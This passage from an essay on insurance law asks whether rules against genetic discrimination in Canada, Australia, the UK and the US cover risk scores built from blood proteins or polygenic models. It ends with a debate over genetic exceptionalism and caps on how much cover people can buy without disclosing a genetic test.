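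Blood tests that predict disease may come into use among healthy people sooner. In 2024, Julia Carrasco-Zanini and co-authors measured nearly 3,000 proteins in the blood of about 42,000 people in UK Biobank. For 67 diseases, adding measurements of 5 to 20 proteins to basic clinical information improved predictions of who would develop the disease. Protein levels reflect genes as well as habits and early disease, and a laboratory can measure them without testing DNA.

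Whether the law covers such scores depends on how each country defines genetic information. Canada's Act covers tests that analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes. *How Old Are You, Actuarily?* (Rud and Uberoi, 2025) examines models that estimate how fast a person's body is ageing. Some read chemical marks on DNA, and Rud and Uberoi think Canadian courts would probably treat those as genetic tests. Others use proteins and would fall outside the Act, even though they can serve the same purpose.

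A risk score that includes a genetic result may also fall outside genetic nondiscrimination rules. Reveiz, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification*, studied BOADICEA, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from a polygenic index, family history, breast density and other factors. They concluded that the resulting risk level may not count as a genetic test result in Canada. If so, a life insurer could ask for it, and a woman who withheld it might later lose her cover for hiding a relevant fact. No court has decided the question.

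The table gives the most likely reading of each rule for a person with no diagnosed disease.

| Rule | Risk score that includes a genetic result | Risk score from blood proteins | Risk score from health records without genetic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINA (health insurers only) | Banned | Banned if the test detects a genetic variant | Outside GINA, but other law bars most health insurers from pricing by health |
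| Florida | Probably banned | Allowed unless the purpose is to obtain genetic information | Allowed |
| Canada | Uncertain, perhaps allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | Uncertain | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Australia | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Allowed, with limits on asking for records |

Australia's limits on the records insurers can request may be the most useful protection against inference. An insurer breaks the law if it asks for a kind of information that includes protected genetic information. The government's explanation of the bill gives the example of requesting someone's full medical file when it probably contains a genetic test. Without the file, the insurer has much less data to put into a model like Delphi-2M. In the United States, ACLI defends life insurers' full access to medical records.

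The Australian definition also depends on an assumption that may not remain true. The Treasury's draft statement treats a genetic predisposition as protected because it "can generally only be identified through genetic testing". An insurer that estimated the same risk from blood proteins could argue that its score contains no information about a genetic test.

Better inference of genetic risk would reduce adverse selection, but it would also remove the protection that nondiscrimination rules give, because people at high risk would pay more even though no insurer had seen their genetic data. And if insurers began to score ordinary blood samples, some people might avoid blood tests.

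### Whether genes deserve special treatment

The bioethicist Thomas Murray discussed "genetic exceptionalism" in 1997, the view that genetic information differs enough from other health information to need its own rules. Boudreau (2016) told a conference of actuaries that nothing was special about genetic information. He pointed out that the Canadian bills would stop insurers from using it but still let them use blood pressure, weight, smoking and health history.

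Suppose two women each have a 30% chance of breast cancer by age 70. One inherited a risky gene variant, and the other had radiotherapy to her chest as a teenager. An Australian insurer may charge the second woman more but not the first, although neither chose her risk.

Defenders reply that a genetic result also reveals something about a person's relatives, who never agreed to a test. Rud and Uberoi worry that an insurer could use a parent's result to raise a child's premium, because Canada's Act requires only the parent's consent. This is a good argument for protecting relatives, as the Australian Act does, but it is hard to reconcile with laws that let insurers ask how a customer's parents died.

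The better defence of these rules is that fear of a surcharge can lead people to refuse genetic tests. Some who refuse will miss treatment that would have kept them well, a harm in addition to the surcharge itself. Charging older people more doesn't have this effect, because nobody can avoid aging.

This defence applies equally to a protein test, a BOADICEA risk level or any other optional check that could lead to prevention. It gives little reason to protect a genetic result that a doctor can do nothing about. A law that applied it consistently would protect voluntary health checks whatever they measured. Such a law would also stop insurers from using cholesterol tests, which many customers have had, so insurers would face far more adverse selection than rare genes have caused.

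One compromise would be a limit on how much cover people can buy without disclosing a genetic test. They could buy enough to pay off a mortgage, and insurers could ask about tests for larger policies. Among the Australians whom Tiller and colleagues surveyed, only 16% thought a limit of A$500,000 or less was appropriate for death cover, and 43% wanted no limit. Most respondents had already received a positive test result, so they had more to gain from a high limit than the average customer.

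A cap also makes the promise harder to explain. Julian Rait of the Australian Medical Association argues that partial bans confuse people and put them off testing. Under Australia's new Act, a doctor can tell a patient that a life insurer may not ask about the test, no matter how much cover the patient wants. Researchers could check whether the simpler message reassures people by comparing how many decline testing before and after October 2026, ideally in time for the first review of the ban in 2031.
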